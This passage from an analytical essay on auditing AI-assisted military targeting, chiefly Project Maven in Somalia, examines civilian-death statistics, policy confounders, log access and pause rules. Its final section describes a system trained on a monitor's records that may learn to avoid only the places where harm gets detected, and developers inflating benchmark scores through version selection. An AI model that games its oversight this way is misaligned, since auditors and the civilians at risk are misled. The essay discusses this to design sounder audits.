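|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, and most of the increase came with the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

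The evidence that strikes became more dangerous is weak. The earlier rate of one in seven represents about nine strikes, and the later rate of a little over one in five represents about 32. If the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall in risk of about four percentage points to a rise of about 17. An auditor would need roughly 680 strikes in each period to distinguish reliably between rates of one in seven and one in five.

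The Intercept published the study under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is accurate about the timing, and Shabibi doesn't claim to have shown that Maven caused the rise. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, is well supported. But the sample was so small that the study could have missed a substantial benefit.

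### Other explanations for the rise

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. According to Bot Mutiny, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one.

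Some loosening began even earlier. The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the US military, reports that the Obama administration widened its authority in 2016 to allow strikes in defense of American and African troops. It cites Airwars data showing 19 strikes that year. If that figure uses the same definition as Shabibi's 64, which isn't certain, roughly 45 of the 64 came in 2017, and the bombing had already sped up before Maven arrived.

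Later strike counts also suggest that policy affected the number of strikes more than software did. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 in Biden's four years, even though the US military kept using Maven. Software that finds more targets may make a faster campaign possible, but the president still decides whether to pursue one.

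Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism of 884 US and coalition air operations in four countries. The review also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may approve a strike and how much harm they may accept, and it found that night attacks produced the largest share of casualties. An auditor would therefore have to compare night strikes with night strikes, which divides a small sample into even smaller ones. The full set of 884 operations, from 18 years of war, is smaller than one of the groups of 1,140.

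The records may also have changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars took over its early Somalia data from another organisation and refined it before launching its own site in 2020. If researchers found half of the harmful strikes in the first period and 70% in the second, the recorded rate would rise from one in seven to one in five with no change in the true rate. The recorded rate also depends on how evidence is graded. Of the 61 alleged incidents in the 2020 data, only 31 were either rated fair by Airwars or confirmed by AFRICOM.

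Other forces also bomb Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for including strikes help catch covert American ones but risk attributing other countries' strikes to the United States. Such mistakes would distort the comparison if they were more common in one period than in the other.

Finally, the later period probably includes many strikes in which nobody used Maven. If Maven contributed to a third of the strikes and doubled their danger, the overall danger would rise by only a third. If it halved their danger, the overall danger would fall by about 17%. Combining the two kinds of strike therefore understates Maven's effect, whether harmful or beneficial, and separating them would require the military's logs.

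The military could have made the question much easier to answer by introducing Maven in some units several months before others, in random order. Auditors could then have compared units with and without it fighting under the same rules in the same months. A force about to adopt a new system can still do this with little extra effort, since it can rarely equip every unit at once.

### The case that AI reduces harm

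Software can search more images than a tired analyst can, and it can detect a family walking into view while the crew is watching a gunman. An article in Lawfare argues that the problem behind the Minab strike was a deeply flawed targeting process, whether or not it involved AI, and that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. A Palantir spokesperson made a broader claim, telling Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

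*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, replies that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh the harm seen in real wars.

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities, deaths per strike and total deaths. A system can make each strike safer and still lead to more deaths if it also makes strikes easier to carry out. In Somalia, the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total the same. Whether the total is the fairer measure depends on what the force would have done otherwise. If the additional strikes replaced artillery fire on a town, civilians might be better off. If they hit low-ranking fighters whom nobody would have attacked before, the deaths of people beside them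 are additional harm.

To make a strong case for AI, a study would therefore have to report both the harm per strike and the number of strikes, and compare them with similar operations that didn't use the software. No public study seems to do this. Shoker and Dorsey add, as Geairon does, that such tools can raise the level of care the law requires, so a military that has a tool for spotting civilians would find it hard to defend leaving it switched off.

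### Who could see the logs

An auditor needs both information about who died and the targeting system's logs. Outside monitors such as Airwars know a good deal about the deaths, but they can't see which strikes used the system. The military can see the logs but has reasons to avoid finding fault with itself.

The Pentagon's inspector general and Congress's auditors are the obvious candidates to audit targeting systems in the United States, because both already examine classified programmes. Neither can force a command to change its practice, and the inspector general's review of civilian harm policy showed how easily a department can leave recommendations unresolved. They may also need help from engineers who understand how the software fails. The contractor that built it employs such engineers but has a commercial interest in the audit's findings.

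The two sides could work together without publishing secrets. A monitor would give its list of incidents, with times and locations, to auditors with security clearance. The auditors would match the list to the strike logs and publish only totals, such as how many strikes were made with and without the system and how many in each group harmed civilians. An enemy would learn very little from totals for a year of bombing. The method works less well for a small campaign, because totals for a month with only three strikes can reveal which one used the software.

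Central Command has publicly credited Maven with a part in the February 2024 strikes, which Airwars describes as the first such statement about individual strikes. This weakens the objection, which some officials would raise, that even admitting to the use of AI gives away a capability. If a military can disclose its use of AI to advertise it, that use can hardly be too secret to share with an auditor who has a clearance.

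US oversight falls short partly because it covers too few systems. According to Hudson, a defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack. This could bring more systems under review, but it would not by itself give anyone outside the Pentagon access to the logs.

### Pausing a system after grave harm

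Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of its data and of how people approved the strike, and a public account of its role. The International Committee of the Red Cross has similarly recommended that forces re-test or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or lawfulness.

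Hudson's rule is modeled on the "error budget" in software engineering. A company agrees in advance how much failure it will accept in a service, and if failures exceed that level, engineers stop releasing new features until they have found and fixed the cause. The risk of applying this to war is that an agreed budget of civilian deaths could turn into an allowance, as a casualty threshold can.

A budget based on counts would also react slowly. Suppose a force expects 2% of strikes to harm civilians and pauses the system if six or more in a batch of 100 do. If the true rate is 2%, a batch would trigger a needless pause about 1.5% of the time, but if the rate has doubled to 4%, it would still trigger a pause only about 21% of the time. If investigators find just 30% of the harmful strikes, even the doubled rate would almost never trigger one. Lowering the limit to four would catch more increases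 but would cause needless pauses in about 14% of batches.

Hudson's rule avoids this delay because one grave incident is enough to trigger a pause. However, a large campaign will probably trigger one even with a good system. If each strike has a one in 10,000 chance of causing grave harm, the chance of at least one such incident in 13,500 strikes is about 74%. A pause would then be a reason to investigate, but it would not show that the system had failed.

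Military planners could also object that a pause in the middle of a battle might leave troops without support, and that the older method that replaces the system might kill more civilians. They could add that an enemy might invent an atrocity to get a useful system switched off, and that a command has a reason not to make an adverse finding if it knows it will lose the system as a result.

Careful drafting could answer some of these objections. Hudson would suspend the system only in comparable missions, so a fault in the database of fixed sites need not affect software that tracks incoming missiles. Planners could continue strikes during the pause by checking each target by hand, which would be slower but is how forces worked until recently. The rule could require credible evidence from more than one source and leave the decision to someone outside the command. The incentive to ignore reports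 of harm is harder to remove, though it would help if failing to investigate a credible report also triggered a pause.

Human Rights Watch makes a different objection, that withdrawing a system fielded too early is not a sufficient safeguard, because the attacker was already using it without being able to anticipate its effects. A stop rule triggered by deaths cannot protect the people already killed, so it is better suited to catching faults that appear only in use than to replacing testing.

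### When developers train on the audit

An audit of civilian harm works best when the system has not adapted to it. Suppose auditors check a system against a monitor's records, and the developer then trains the next version on those records to make it safer. The new version may learn to avoid harming civilians or, as in the example of towns and villages, only to avoid places where the monitor is good at finding harm. Recorded harm falls in both cases, so auditors can no longer tell from the records which has happened.

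A system trained on one monitor's records of civilian harm has to be checked against a separate source that misses different things, such as visits to randomly chosen strike sites or interviews with a sample of households nearby. Training on half of the monitor's incidents and testing on the other half can show that the system hasn't simply memorised them, but it can't reveal harm the monitor missed. If the monitor never hears from remote villages, incidents there will be missing from both halves.

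A developer can spoil a test without training on it, by using it to choose between versions. Suppose a company uses a benchmark like Drinkall's, with 30 runs for each model, to compare 20 versions that would each strike a civilian target in a third of their runs over the long term. By luck, the best of the 20 will typically do so in only about five of its 30 runs, or 17%. The company could honestly report that score, which is half the true rate. Retesting the chosen version on new scenarios would reveal the error, which is a good reason for examiners to keep some scenarios secret and replace them often.

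Keeping audit data away from developers can leave known faults unrepaired. If an investigation shows that a system repeatedly mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks, the developer should fix the fault, even if that makes the audit data less independent. The auditors can describe the fault and let the company collect new images of water tankers, without handing over the full list of incidents. After that, they can use the tanker cases only to check whether the repair worked. To find other faults, they need data from strikes and sources that played no part in the repair.
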